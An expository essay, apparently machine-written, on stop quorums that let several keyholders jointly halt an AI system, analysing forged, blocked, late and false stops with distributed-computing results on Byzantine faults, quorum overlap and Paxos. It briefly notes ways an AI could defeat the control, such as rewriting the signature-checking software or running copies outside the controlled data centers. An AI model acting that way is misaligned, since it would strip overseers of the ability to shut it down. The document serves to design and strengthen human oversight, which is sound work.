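# Stop quorums for AI systems: the trade-off between forged stops and blocked stops

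## What a stop quorum is and how it can fail

A stop quorum is a rule under which an AI system halts only when at least k of its n keyholders sign the order. A keyholder is any party authorized to sign, which may be a person, an institution or a machine. A single stop button would be simpler, but whoever holds it can shut down a service that hospitals or banks rely on, and if the holder is asleep or bribed, nobody can shut it down. Spreading the power over several keyholders can reduce both dangers, and the choice of k determines how much of each remains.

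Rules like this are familiar in distributed computing, which studies how machines cooperate over networks that may fail. The field has theorems about what such a rule can guarantee when some signers are corrupt, some are absent, and the network is slow or cut. These theorems rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook when applying them to an AI system instead of a database.

### One order, from request to halt

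Suppose a company runs an AI service in two data centers, East and West. Each data center has a controlled machine, the computer that checks signatures and halts the AI system in that building. There are seven keyholders. A and B are officers of the company, C is its on-call engineer, D is an outside auditor, E is a national regulator, F is a university laboratory and G is an automated monitor. Each keyholder has a private key for signing, and both controlled machines store the seven matching public keys, which can verify a signature but cannot produce one. Let k be four, an arbitrary choice for now.

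At two in the morning, G raises an alarm because the service is sending large files to an address nobody recognizes. C writes a stop order that names the service, both data centers, a serial number and an expiry time, and sends it to the other six. This step can fail if C is asleep or the message reaches only some of them. C may also describe the incident wrongly, leading honest keyholders to sign a stop they would have refused had they known the facts. No counting rule protects against this error, because a signature proves only who approved an order.

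Each keyholder who receives the request reads it and signs or declines. B cannot sign because she has lost the hardware token that stores her key. The regulator's duty officer cannot sign without permission from a superior who is on a plane. A thief copied the laboratory's key last month and can sign as F at any time. D has taken a bribe from a competitor and will sign anything that hurts the company, or withhold a signature from an order that the company urgently needs.

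Once C has four signatures, the bundle goes to both controlled machines. It can reach West but not East, which leaves half the service running, or it can arrive an hour late. An attacker who recorded last year's genuine order can also resend it, so the order carries a serial number and an expiry time.

The machines then verify the signatures, count the different signers and compare the expiry time with the clock. A bug may let one keyholder's signature count twice. A machine with an old list of public keys will reject the signature of a keyholder who changed keys last week, and one whose clock is too far ahead will reject a valid order as expired. If the AI system can rewrite the software that does the checking, the number of signatures no longer determines whether the machines stop.

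In the last step, the machine halts the AI system by ending its processes or cutting the power to its servers. A supervisor program that normally restarts crashed services may start the system again a second later. Any copy outside the two data centers will keep running regardless of what the seven sign.

These mishaps lead to four kinds of failure, and it pays to keep them apart because the cure for one often makes another worse.

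| Failure | What happens | An instance with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Forged stop | The AI system halts on an order that no honest keyholder approved | A thief holds four keys and signs an order with them |
| Blocked stop | Every honest keyholder within reach approves, yet the AI system runs on | Two keyholders are away and two are corrupt; the other three sign in vain |
| Late stop | A valid order takes effect after its deadline | The rules allow 60 seconds and East halts after nine minutes |
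| False stop | The AI system halts although nobody entitled to order a halt wanted one | A power cut shuts West down |

The definition of a forged stop is lenient. If three corrupt keyholders sign and one honest keyholder adds the fourth signature, the stop is not forged, because one honest party looked at the order and agreed. False stops are the widest class. They include every forged stop, on the view that corrupt keyholders have forfeited their right to order one, and also halts that involve no order. An outage can cause such a halt, and so can keyholders refusing to renew permission to run in systems where that permission expires.

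### Absent and Byzantine keyholders

A keyholder can fail by being absent or by cheating, and the proofs treat these very differently. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* sorts processor faults into four kinds, in order of increasing severity. A fail-stop processor works correctly until it stops, and then never restarts, like a keyholder who permanently loses her token. A processor with an omission fault follows the rules but loses some of the messages it sends or receives, like a regulator's office whose spam filter blocks some legitimate emails. A keyholder with either fault is absent, whether for one order or permanently.

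The two remaining kinds are both Byzantine, meaning that the processor may do anything. They differ in whether messages carry signatures that nobody else can forge. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes generals camped around a city who coordinate by messenger and have traitors among them. A traitorous commander can order one lieutenant to attack and another to retreat. When the first lieutenant hears from the second that the order was to retreat, he cannot tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying.

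D could try the same trick if the keyholders sent their signatures straight to the machines instead of through C. He could send his signature to East and withhold it from West. East would count four signatures and halt, while West would count three and keep running. Having C collect the signatures into one bundle prevents this, but it makes C a target for bribery.

Stop orders belong to the signed case, so D can misuse his own key but cannot sign as E. This assumption fails when a key is stolen, and the usual fix is to count the key's owner as Byzantine, or corrupt, even if everyone at the laboratory is honest. A Byzantine keyholder can also stay silent, which others cannot distinguish from a lost token. Each corrupt keyholder can therefore add a signature to forged orders and withhold one from genuine orders.

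Lamport and colleagues also had to decide what a lieutenant should do when a traitorous commander sends no order, and they made retreat the default. A stop quorum also has a default, which in the plain form is to keep the system running.

### Partitions and slow networks

A network failure can block a stop order even when all seven keyholders are honest and awake. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* describes a partition as splitting a system's servers into groups that cannot communicate with each other. Suppose A, B and C reach the service through East, the other four reach it through West, and the two sites lose their connection to each other. If all seven sign a stop order, West collects four signatures and halts, but East keeps running because it collects only three of the four it needs.

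Dwork and colleagues treat network delay separately from faulty keyholders, using three models of timing. They reject the alternative of counting a keyholder as faulty whenever its message is overdue. If the time limit is too short, all the keyholders could soon count as faulty, and a guarantee that holds with up to two faults doesn't hold with seven.

In a synchronous system, message delay has a known upper bound. Suppose a private line connects every keyholder to C and to both data centers and delivers each message within two seconds. If C gets no answer in the time allowed, C can conclude that the keyholder is absent or is keeping silent on purpose. The model also needs a limit on how slowly the participants work, which may be harder to guarantee than message delay when they are people woken at two in the morning.

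In an asynchronous system, there is no limit on how long a message can take to arrive. For example, the seven might communicate over the public internet while an attacker floods it with traffic. Their messages may still get through, but nobody can say when, and C cannot tell whether a keyholder is dead or the connection is slow.

Partial synchrony lies between these. In one version, a bound exists but nobody knows what it is. In the other, which fits stop orders better, the bound is known but holds only after some unknown moment, the "global stabilization time". The flooding attack will end and two-second delivery will resume, but C doesn't know whether that will take a minute or several days. Read literally, the model requires the bound to hold forever after that moment, which doesn't happen in any real network. Dwork and colleagues point out that it need only hold long enough for the protocol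 to finish.

### Safety and liveness

The guarantees anyone could want from the seven-keyholder system can be sorted into safety and liveness. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one must prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls borrowing the names from Petri nets, an older mathematical model of concurrent processes. Today people usually summarize safety as "nothing bad ever happens" and liveness as "something good eventually happens".

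Lamport made safety rigorous in 1984. A year later Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, did the same for liveness. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of runs that count as acceptable. Write σ for a run and σᵢ for its first i states. P is a safety property if every unacceptable run goes wrong at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it:

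if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

P is a liveness property if no finite beginning α is ever beyond rescue:

for every finite α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

"No forged stop" is a safety property. If West halts at 02:14 on four stolen signatures, the property has been violated, and nothing that happens later can change that. "A valid stop eventually happens" is a liveness property, because however long the AI system has kept running after a valid order, it might still halt. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A stop quorum needs one of each, since the system should halt only on a valid order (safety) and should halt after every valid order (liveness).

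Preventing forged stops and letting valid ones through are each easy alone, but it is hard to build a machine that does both. Lamport notes in *Session 9 Liveness* that a program can trivially keep two processes from using a shared resource at the same time if no process ever uses it. Similarly, cutting a controlled machine's stop cable prevents forged stops. A machine that halts on any message from anybody never blocks a valid stop order that reaches it.

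The terms "safety" and "liveness" will seem reversed to readers from AI safety, who may well call the halted state of the seven-keyholder service the safe one. In distributed computing, the safety property here is "no forged stop", so the forbidden event is a halt, and getting the AI system to stop at all is a matter of liveness. Advice from one field can therefore mislead people in the other. Database designers often put safety first when the network fails, preferring no answer to a wrong one, and Gilbert and Lynch call this perhaps the most common approach. A stop quorum built on the same principle keeps the AI system running whenever there is doubt about the stop order. From here on, "safety" on its own has only the computing sense.

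### Why a deadline is a safety property

A promise that a system will "eventually" halt is weak, because a halt months later would satisfy it. Gilbert and Lynch concede that in most real systems a sufficiently late response is as bad as none. Anyone who wants to stop an AI system will ask for a deadline, so that it halts within T seconds after a valid order arrives.

This is formally a safety property, although it sounds like a stronger liveness property. If T is 60 and the order arrives at 02:10:00, a log showing the service still running at 02:11:01 proves the breach, and no later event can repair it. The length of T makes no difference. Lamport gives the example of a program that must finish in less than a billion years, where observing the first billion years is enough to know whether it failed. By contrast, no log of any length can refute "it stops eventually", because the service could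 still stop after the log ends.

Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, says a little more cautiously that such bounded promises have "many characteristics of safety". He attributes the shift toward safety to the fact that time always advances, and he defines safety and liveness relative to conditions like that one. This condition matters in practice because if East measures the 60 seconds on its own clock and the clock freezes at 59, the deadline never passes and East's log never shows a breach.

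With a deadline T, the conflict is between two safety properties, no forged stop and no overrun, so "safety first" cannot decide between them even in the computing sense of "safety". Liveness is still useful because a system that cannot guarantee an eventual stop cannot guarantee one within any T. A single proof that an eventual stop cannot be guaranteed therefore rules out a guarantee for every deadline. The converse does not hold, since a system can be certain to stop eventually and still miss any given deadline.

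Dwork and colleagues require an algorithm to keep its safety conditions however badly the network behaves, but they don't require it to finish unless the delay bound eventually holds. This approach is reasonable for protecting a stop quorum against forgery, because network delay doesn't create signatures. Four stolen keys are as dangerous on a fast network as on a slow one. However, the quorum can meet its deadline only while messages arrive on time.

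### The claim to be tested

The claim is that no quorum rule can both maximize resistance to forgery and guarantee a prompt stop. Requiring all seven keyholders to sign gives the most resistance to forgery, but then one sleeping keyholder blocks every stop. Even a modest k cannot guarantee a prompt stop on a network with no limit on delays. Gilbert and Lynch state a general version of this claim as a fundamental fact, that an unreliable distributed system cannot achieve both safety and liveness. Their wording is broader than the theorems they discuss, which concern servers that must return the latest stored value and processes that must all agree on one of several values. A stop order looks simpler than either problem because it travels in one direction and nobody proposes a rival value, so we need to check whether each theorem applies to stop quorums before using it as evidence against them.

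Several kinds of evidence bear on stop quorums, and they deserve different levels of trust. Proofs are the strongest where their assumptions hold, but those assumptions need close examination when the proofs are applied to stop orders. Reliability models assign probabilities to absent signers and false alarms, and are only as good as their estimates, especially of how often several signers fail together. Industrial trip systems, which shut down a plant when enough sensors signal a problem, add engineering practice to those models. Blockchain networks have a record of emergency pauses with real money at stake, although they pause a ledger or a program on it rather than an AI system. Tests on AI runtimes and on AI models that vote are the closest to stopping an AI system by quorum. Current proposals for stop authority over AI systems show what their designers want, but provide little other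 evidence until somebody tries them.

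## How many signatures a stop order should need

Choosing k fixes two limits at once. A forged stop takes k keys, so an attacker who controls k − 1 of them is one short. Blocking a stop takes enough silence to leave fewer than k signers, which means n − k + 1 silent keyholders, so the rule still works when n − k of them are silent. The two tolerances always have the same sum:

(k − 1) + (n − k) = n − 1.

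Raising k, the number of signatures required, by one lets the system tolerate one more corrupt keyholder but one fewer silent one, so the total it can tolerate stays the same. Each added keyholder raises that total by only one, so tolerating one more of both kinds takes two more keyholders.

A blocking set is a group whose silence is enough to prevent an order, and under a k-of-n rule any n − k + 1 keyholders form one. The service with seven keyholders has these options:

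| k | Corrupt keyholders who still cannot forge a stop | Silent keyholders who still cannot block one | Smallest blocking set | Corrupt keyholders who can do neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column assumes that corrupt keyholders sign or stay silent, whichever does more harm. Its values are the smaller of the two tolerances and peak at k = 4.

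Four of seven is an example of the balanced case, n = 2k − 1, which *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) recommends for guarding a secret key. The method splits the key into n pieces so that it can be rebuilt from any k of them. The key is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree k − 1, and each piece is another point on the curve. Any k points determine the polynomial, while k − 1 points fit every possible key equally well. With seven pieces and k = 4, the owner can lose three pieces and still recover the key, and a thief who copies three of the remaining four learns nothing about the key.

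Shamir also illustrated the trade-off with a company that signs its checks digitally. If every executive has the whole key, signing is convenient but fraud is easy. If all of them must cooperate, fraud is hard, but any one of them can "paralyze" the group. A threshold lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block. By the sum above, choosing the size of the majority needed to act also sets the size of the minority needed to block.

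### Requiring every signature

A seven-out-of-seven quorum, the last row of the table, tolerates six corrupt keyholders but no absent ones. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security. They write f for the number of compromised components a system tolerates and k for the number of correct ones it needs. If a key is split into three parts and all three are needed, f = 2 for secrecy and k = 3 for use.

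The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design such schemes, required all three trustees to decrypt the result of its 2025 election, so that no two of them could collude to read individual votes. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key, and the association had to nullify the election. It then started a new one and decided to require only two of the three keys from then on, a change that heise online's *WTF* describes as slightly weakening the security. The association went from tolerating two colluding trustees and no absent ones to tolerating one of each. It could vote again, but starting over doesn't help a company whose AI system should already be off.

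A backup copy of Yung's key would have saved the election. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for AI chips that run only while they hold a valid license, recommends keeping backups of the license-signing keys in several distant places in case someone destroys the originals. It also recommends a quorum of independent parties to guard against theft of the keys. But as Shamir pointed out, every extra copy increases the danger of a breach, so these two remedies work against each other unless the backups are at least as hard to steal as the originals.

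In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) considers AI agents that have halted and that their own recovery routines could not restart. A decision about such an agent, such as whether it may resume, is valid only if k different people have signed the same record. Fernandez proves that an attacker with fewer than k keys cannot forge a decision without breaking the signature scheme. He also claims that every halt gets resolved, except when a signing device is unreachable. That exception is fairly harmless in his setting because the agent stays halted while signers are missing, but when signers are missing for a stop order, the AI system keeps running.

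Fernandez mentions k = ⌈n/2⌉ + 1 as a strict-majority threshold. For seven keyholders the formula gives five signatures, although four are already a majority. Requiring the fifth means that only two keyholders can be absent, rather than three.

### Corrupt and absent keyholders together

Real trouble rarely comes in one kind at a time. Suppose up to b keyholders are Byzantine and up to c others are merely absent. To prevent forgery, k must be larger than b. To let a genuine stop through, the honest keyholders within reach must be able to supply all k signatures themselves, because the corrupt ones may keep silent. In the worst case there are n − b − c of them, so

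b + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − b − c.

Some k satisfies both conditions only if

n ≥ 2b + c + 1.

Each corrupt keyholder costs twice as much as an absent one, because he can help to forge as well as to block.

On the night of the alarm, B and E were absent, D had taken a bribe, and a thief had F's key. If F counts as corrupt, then b = 2 and c = 2, and the formula requires 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 keyholders. Seven are therefore just enough, but only with k = 3. The company had set k = 4, so the three signatures from A, C and G could not halt the service. With k = 3 they would have halted it, and D and the thief together would still have been one signature short of forging a stop order.

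Counting F as corrupt is pessimistic, because the thief can add a signature but cannot stop the laboratory from adding its own. If somebody there answers C's request, four genuine signatures still arrive. If the laboratory discovers the theft and every controlled machine deletes the laboratory's key, F becomes an absent keyholder instead of a Byzantine one. The minimum then drops to 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and either k = 2 or k = 3 works.

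When n exceeds the minimum, more than one value of k satisfies the bounds. With one corrupt and one absent keyholder out of seven, any k from 2 to 5 works, and the choice depends on which failure would be worse if the estimates of b and c turn out too low. In *Safety vs. Liveness in the Stellar Network*, Mazières (2019) defends large quorums for Stellar, a payment network whose protocol he designed, arguing that money spent twice does far more damage than a delayed payment. Hospitals that depend on an AI service might similarly fear a forged stop more than a blocked one and ask for k = 5. Someone more worried about an AI system that nobody can stop would choose k = 2.

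The lower bound k ≥ b + 1 guarantees only one honest signature on any order. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, use the same argument for replicated data: if at most f servers are faulty and a reader accepts only values that f + 1 servers return, at least one correct server returned the accepted value. For a stop order, one honest signature may be weak protection, because with b = 2 and k = 3, two corrupt keyholders need to deceive only one honest colleague.

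A stricter demand is that honest signers outnumber corrupt ones on every valid order. Among k signers up to b may be corrupt, so k − b must exceed b, which gives

k ≥ 2b + 1 and hence n ≥ 3b + c + 1.

If two of the seven keyholders are corrupt, k has to be 5, and the conspirators must now deceive three honest people to forge a stop. A genuine stop then needs signatures from all five honest keyholders, so none of them can be absent. To also tolerate two absentees, as on the night of the alarm, the system would need nine keyholders.

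### Groups instead of numbers

All these formulas treat keyholders as interchangeable, so any b of them may be corrupt. Malkhi and Reiter replace b with a list of "fail-prone" sets, each a group of servers that might fail together, and assume that some set on the list contains all the faulty servers. Their examples include servers under the same administration, which an attacker may capture together, and servers with identical hardware and software, which may share a weakness.

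For stop orders, it helps to keep one list of the groups of keyholders that may forge a stop and another of the groups that may fall silent. If a group on the first list and a group on the second together include every keyholder, no rule based only on the approving signatures can both prevent forged stops and let every genuine stop through.

The proof compares two scenarios. Let X be A, B and C, and let Y be D, E, F and G.

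1. There is a real emergency. D, E, F and G are unreachable. A, B and C are honest and sign a stop order. Every honest keyholder within reach has approved it, so the machine has to halt.
2. There is no emergency. A, B and C are corrupt and sign the same order, while D, E, F and G are honest and see no reason to sign. No honest keyholder has approved the order, so the machine must not halt.

The machine receives the same three signatures in both scenarios. If it halts, it carries out a forged stop in the second, and if it keeps running, it blocks a genuine stop in the first. The argument works for any X and Y that cover U, because the keyholders outside Y, who sign in the first scenario, all belong to X and can sign corruptly in the second. Waiting doesn't help, since no more signatures are coming. Choosing at random doesn't help much either, because a machine that halts with probability p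 on these signatures errs with probability 1 − p in the first scenario and p in the second, and at least one of these is a half or more.

The machine could distinguish the two scenarios if it also accepted signed objections and waited a few minutes for them. D, E, F and G would object in the second scenario but are out of reach in the first. This helps as long as objections arrive in time and only honest keyholders object. However, a corrupt keyholder can object to a genuine stop. If D, E, F and G are corrupt in the first scenario instead of out of reach, the machine receives three approvals and four objections in both scenarios and cannot distinguish them. For the same reason, objections don't lower the bound n ≥ 2b + c + 1. With only 2b + c keyholders, b may approve, b may object and c may be absent, and the machine cannot determine which group of b is corrupt.

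If no such pair of groups covers U, a working rule is to halt when the signers do not all belong to a single group that may forge. Every accepted order then has at least one honest signer. Whichever group falls silent, the remaining keyholders do not all belong to a single group that may forge, so their signatures suffice. In Malkhi and Reiter's work, a client reading a value applies the same test before accepting it.

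This result also shows that the n − 1 limit applies to any way of weighing approvals, not just k-of-n rules. If a rule could withstand any s corrupt keyholders and, separately, any t silent ones, with s + t = n, we could take s keyholders as X and the other t as Y, and the two scenarios would rule it out.

Malkhi and Reiter's conditions are stricter because their servers must let a later reader find the latest value, which requires any two quorums to overlap in enough correct servers. With signed data, no three fail-prone sets may cover all the servers, and with unsigned data, no four may. If any f of the n servers can fail, these conditions become n > 3f and n > 4f. A stop order that has no conflicting order to override needs only that no two fail-prone sets cover all the signers.

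### Three keyholders with one employer

A, B and C all work for the company that runs the AI service. One instruction from the chief executive could make all three sign or keep them from signing. The seven keyholders therefore represent only five independent parties: the company, D, E, F and G.

No signature requirement can withstand every possible pair of corrupt parties. The worst pairs include the company and so control four keys, for instance those of A, B, C and D. To prevent these four from forging a stop order, the required number of signatures, k, must be at least 5. But if the same four stay silent, only three keyholders remain to issue a stop, so k must also be at most 3.

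The quorum should count parties, with the company casting one vote and three votes out of five halting the service. Two corrupt parties then cannot force a stop on their own, and they cannot block one by staying silent, because the other three can still supply the votes. Malkhi and Reiter similarly treat each cluster of servers as one "super-element".

The company's single vote also needs a rule for how many of A, B and C must agree to cast it. If any one of them can cast it, one stolen token is enough to misuse it. If all three must agree, B's lost token prevents the company from voting. Requiring two of the three protects against either one stolen token or one lost token.

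Grouping can make forgery easier. If D, E and F turn corrupt while the company stays honest, they hold three of the five votes and can forge a stop, which a plain four-of-seven rule would have prevented. The better rule depends on which keyholders are more likely to fail together, and the designer may not know. For example, if G, the automated monitor, runs on the company's servers, it belongs with A, B and C. That leaves four parties, which can withstand only one corrupt party. If all seven keyholders use the same model of hardware token and a single flaw can expose every key, then U itself is a group that may forge, and no signature rule helps.

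To count parties, the machine must be able to identify the signers. It can do this with seven separate signatures, but generally not with a threshold signature, which the keyholders produce jointly without ever assembling the key. The designer of a threshold scheme therefore has to build the grouping into how the shares are handed out. Shamir suggested something similar for a company, with three shares for the president, two for each vice-president and one for each other executive, so that the president can sign a check alone. NIST (2026) issued its first public call for threshold schemes for signing and other tasks in January and is still collecting them.

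Stellar had this problem in practice. Minjeong Kim, Yujin Kwon and Yongdae Kim, researchers at KAIST in Korea, found that the network could no longer agree on anything if two particular nodes disappeared. The Stellar foundation ran both, so a single organization controlled a blocking set. Mazières conceded that the finding was true when the researchers submitted their paper, but wrote in April 2019 that neither the foundation nor any two nodes could still halt the network.

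### Likelihood and judgment

The bound n ≥ 2b + c + 1 holds even on a perfect network, because its proof doesn't assume that any message is late. A bad network makes the problem worse by increasing the number of silent keyholders.

The number of corrupt keyholders a quorum can tolerate is also a worst-case bound. Four corrupt keyholders can forge a four-of-seven stop, but the count doesn't measure how likely four are to turn corrupt. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) criticizes describing a system by the number of faults it tolerates. Four-node and five-node clusters running PBFT, a well-known protocol for Byzantine faults, look equally good by that measure because both tolerate one fault. Once fault probabilities are included, the fifth node makes a safety failure 42 to 60 times less likely and a liveness failure about 1.67 times more likely. Adding keyholders can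 also raise the risk of forgery. Brandão and colleagues note that every additional share gives an attacker another target, so a scheme with a low threshold may be easier to break than a single key. With k = 1 and seven keyholders, for example, a thief can forge a stop by stealing any one of seven tokens.

Honest keyholders can still misjudge a request. Even under the stricter rule, a misleading request from C can deceive all of them at once. They may also refuse a stop that is needed. On the night of the alarm, even with k = 3, A, C and G must all approve the stop. If A thinks the file transfers are a routine backup, the service keeps running although the rule has worked as designed. A designer who expects some honest keyholders to hesitate has to count them as absent, and allowing for one of them that night would have required an eighth keyholder.

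## Why stop and restart orders need overlapping quorums

The rules so far cover only stop orders, but a halted service will usually have to start again, and the restart order needs signatures too. Suppose the company uses k = 3, which would have worked on the night of the alarm, for both orders. A week later the file transfers resume. A, B and C sign a stop order. D, E and F think the transfers are a routine backup and sign a restart order to cancel the stop. Nobody has cheated, and both orders reach both data centers, where each controlled machine obeys whichever valid order arrived last. East receives the restart and then the stop, so it ends up halted. West receives them the other way round and ends up running.

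Both groups may give their orders the same number, say 12, so a rule that the highest number takes precedence can't always decide between them. If a stop also overrides a restart with the same number, both sites halt once each has received both orders. But until the stop reaches West, West runs on a restart order that looks valid, and nobody who sees that order can tell whether a stop numbered 12 exists. This matters most after a halt, when three keyholders could switch West back on while an order to keep it off was still on its way. To remove this uncertainty, the quorum rule has to ensure that only one of the two orders can ever collect enough signatures.

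### Counting the overlap

In distributed computing, a quorum is a group large enough to authorize an action, and the guarantee comes from making every two quorums overlap. If each order needs signatures from q of the n keyholders, two orders need 2q signatures, so at least 2q − n keyholders must sign both. With n = 7 and q = 3, this number is negative, so the two groups need not share anyone. Raising q to 4 ensures that they share at least one keyholder.

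An honest keyholder in the overlap prevents the conflict by refusing to sign the second order, but a corrupt one signs both. If up to b keyholders are corrupt, the overlap must contain at least b + 1, so that one of them is honest:

2q − n ≥ b + 1.

The rule therefore prevents conflicting orders as long as no more than 2q − n − 1 keyholders are corrupt, and it lets orders through as long as no more than n − q are silent. Mazières uses the same two formulas to describe ordinary consensus systems, in which every node counts equally. For seven keyholders they give:

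| q | Keyholders that any two quorums share | Corrupt keyholders who still cannot produce conflicting orders | Corrupt keyholders who still cannot forge a single order | Silent keyholders who still cannot block an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

For a single order, the tolerances for corrupt and silent keyholders add up to n − 1. When two orders can conflict, the silent ones count double:

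(2q − n − 1) + 2(n − q) = n − 1.

Lowering q from 6 to 5 lets one more keyholder be silent. It reduces protection against forgery by one, from 5 to 4, but protection against conflict by two, from 4 to 2.

Attackers can produce conflicting orders more easily than forged ones because they can use honest signatures. Suppose q = 5 and D, E and F are corrupt. They are two keys short of forging an order by themselves. But if A and B want a stop while C and G want a restart, D, E and F can sign both orders, giving each five signatures.

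Absent keyholders also cost more than before. With b corrupt and c absent, the remaining honest keyholders must be able to reach q by themselves, so q can be at most n − b − c. Combined with the overlap condition, this gives

n ≥ 3b + 2c + 1,

compared with 2b + c + 1 for a single order. On the night of the alarm b and c were both 2, so the company would need eleven keyholders instead of seven.

*Orcaella* (Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino, 2026) applies this count to a protocol that keeps many copies of a database consistent. In one configuration, 99 machines vote and 77 votes make a quorum. Any two quorums share at least 55 machines, so 54 cheating machines cannot produce two conflicting certificates on the protocol's slower, more resilient path. But the protocol stalls if 23 machines stop voting.

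If no honest keyholders are absent, the condition is n > 3b, the limit that Malkhi and Reiter proved for signed data. They also gave a sufficient quorum size, (n + b + 1)/2 rounded up, which is five for seven keyholders of whom up to two may be corrupt. They assume an asynchronous network in which every message between correct parties eventually arrives. The size of the overlap does not depend on the network's speed. Their quorums are for storing and reading a value, which is an easier task than consensus.

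### One signature per numbered period

The counting argument works only if honest keyholders refuse to sign both orders, but those who signed a stop must still be able to approve a later restart. Numbering the periods allows both. Every order names its period, an honest keyholder signs only one of the two orders in each period, and a machine obeys the valid order with the highest number. If a stop succeeds in period 12, those who want the service back collect signatures for a restart in period 13, and A can sign it even though she signed the stop. East may receive the restart later than West, but two valid orders with the same number cannot contradict each other.

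Malkhi and Reiter use timestamps in the same way. In a version of their protocol that also tolerates cheating clients, a correct server approves at most one value per timestamp. Any two quorums share a correct server, so two correct servers never accept different values with the same timestamp.

The drawback is that a period can pass without a valid order. If q = 5 and three honest keyholders sign a stop while three others sign a restart, neither order can get more than four signatures, even with G's. The keyholders then have to open period 13 and try again, while the service continues in whatever state it was in. Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino accept a similar drawback in their protocol. An honest machine proposes at most one checkpoint for each position in the log, and they concede that progress can halt if the honest machines split between two branches.

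Keyholders also need a reliable record of what they have signed. If the company restores G, the automated monitor, from last night's backup, G may lose its record of signing the stop in period 12 and may sign the restart as well. It then counts as corrupt, although nobody has tampered with it. A signing token that stores the number of the last period it signed for and blocks a second signature for that period would prevent this mistake by people as well as machines.

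### Fewer signatures to stop than to restart

Two stop orders don't contradict each other, so it does no harm if they have no signer in common. Only a stop and a restart have to overlap. If a stop needs s signatures and a restart needs r, the two groups share at least s + r − n keyholders, and the condition becomes

s + r ≥ n + b + 1.

Two restart orders can conflict if one is for the old version of the AI system and the other is for a patched version. Restart quorums then need the same overlap with each other as with stop quorums, which they automatically have whenever r is at least as large as s.

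With seven keyholders, two of them possibly corrupt, s and r must add up to at least 10:

| Signatures to stop | Signatures to restart | Silent keyholders who can block a stop | Silent keyholders who can block a restart | What two corrupt keyholders can block by silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | Any restart |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Any restart |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | Neither order |

On the night of the alarm, A, C and G could have halted the service only if s = 3. Suppose that by noon B has a new token and the regulator has reached the official whose permission it needed. A, B, C, E and G can now sign a restart, which is enough if r = 5. If r = 6, they also need the laboratory. If r = 7, they need both the laboratory and D, who has taken a bribe to hurt the company.

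A stop needs at least b + 1 signatures to prevent b corrupt keyholders from forging it. If s is set to that minimum, the condition requires r = n, so every keyholder must sign a restart. If b corrupt keyholders must not be able to block a restart, r can be at most n − b, and s must be at least 2b + 1. For seven keyholders and b = 2, the only option is five signatures for a stop and five for a restart. A company willing to plan for just one corrupt keyholder could require three signatures for a stop and six for a restart, which lets a stop through with four keyholders silent and a restart with one silent.

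Paxos, a widely used consensus algorithm by Lamport, allows a similar exchange. It works in two phases. A machine that wants to propose a value first asks the others to promise to ignore older proposals and to report any value they have already accepted. It then asks them to accept a value. Each phase traditionally needed a majority. Howard, Malkhi and Spiegelman (2016), in *Flexible Paxos*, proved that two quorums of the same phase need not overlap at all, provided that every quorum of one phase overlaps every quorum of the other. With N machines this means

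|Q₁| + |Q₂| > N,

which is the stop-and-restart condition with b = 0. Their machines may crash but don't cheat. The proof that no two different values can win holds in an asynchronous network, while a guarantee of progress needs some assumption about timing.

The second phase runs constantly and the first only when a leader fails, so Howard and colleagues suggest requiring fewer machines for the second phase. With ten machines, three can accept a value if eight take part in replacing a leader. They also consider the extreme case in which one machine can accept a value but all N must take part in replacing a leader. If the leader then fails, the system cannot recover until every machine is back up. This closely resembles a service that one keyholder can halt but only all of them together can restart. However, the similarity is only in how many participants each step needs, because the two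 phases of Paxos are steps toward one decision, while stop and restart are opposing orders.

The sum of the quorum sizes can be much smaller if the rule specifies groups of keyholders instead of just counting signatures. Howard and colleagues arrange twenty machines in four rows of five and use rows for one phase and columns for the other. Applied to stop orders, any full column of four keyholders could order a stop and any full row of five could order a restart. The two quorums would total nine signatures, compared with 21 under a rule that only counts signatures. But a row and a column share only one keyholder, so one corrupt keyholder can break the guarantee. Some sets of twelve absentees would leave a full column intact, but five absentees, one from each column, are enough to block every stop.

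*Relaxed Paxos* (Howard and Mortier, 2022) weakens the overlap requirement further. Once a proposer learns that somebody proposed a value in an earlier round, its quorum no longer needs to overlap with the quorums that accepted values in that round or before it. This works because the proposer then proposes that same value again. It doesn't work for stop orders, because people asking for a restart know about the stop and want to reverse it.

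### Separate limits for safety and liveness

Later consensus protocols let different participants choose different trade-offs. In these protocols, machines called replicas vote, and clients read the votes and act on them, so keyholders correspond to replicas and controlled machines to clients. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) lets each client choose how many votes it requires before treating a decision as final. If the n replicas use quorums of size q_r among themselves and a client requires q_c votes, that client is safe under partial synchrony while fewer than q_c + q_r − n replicas are faulty, which is the same overlap as s + r − n. The client also makes progress if at most n − q_c replicas are Byzantine.

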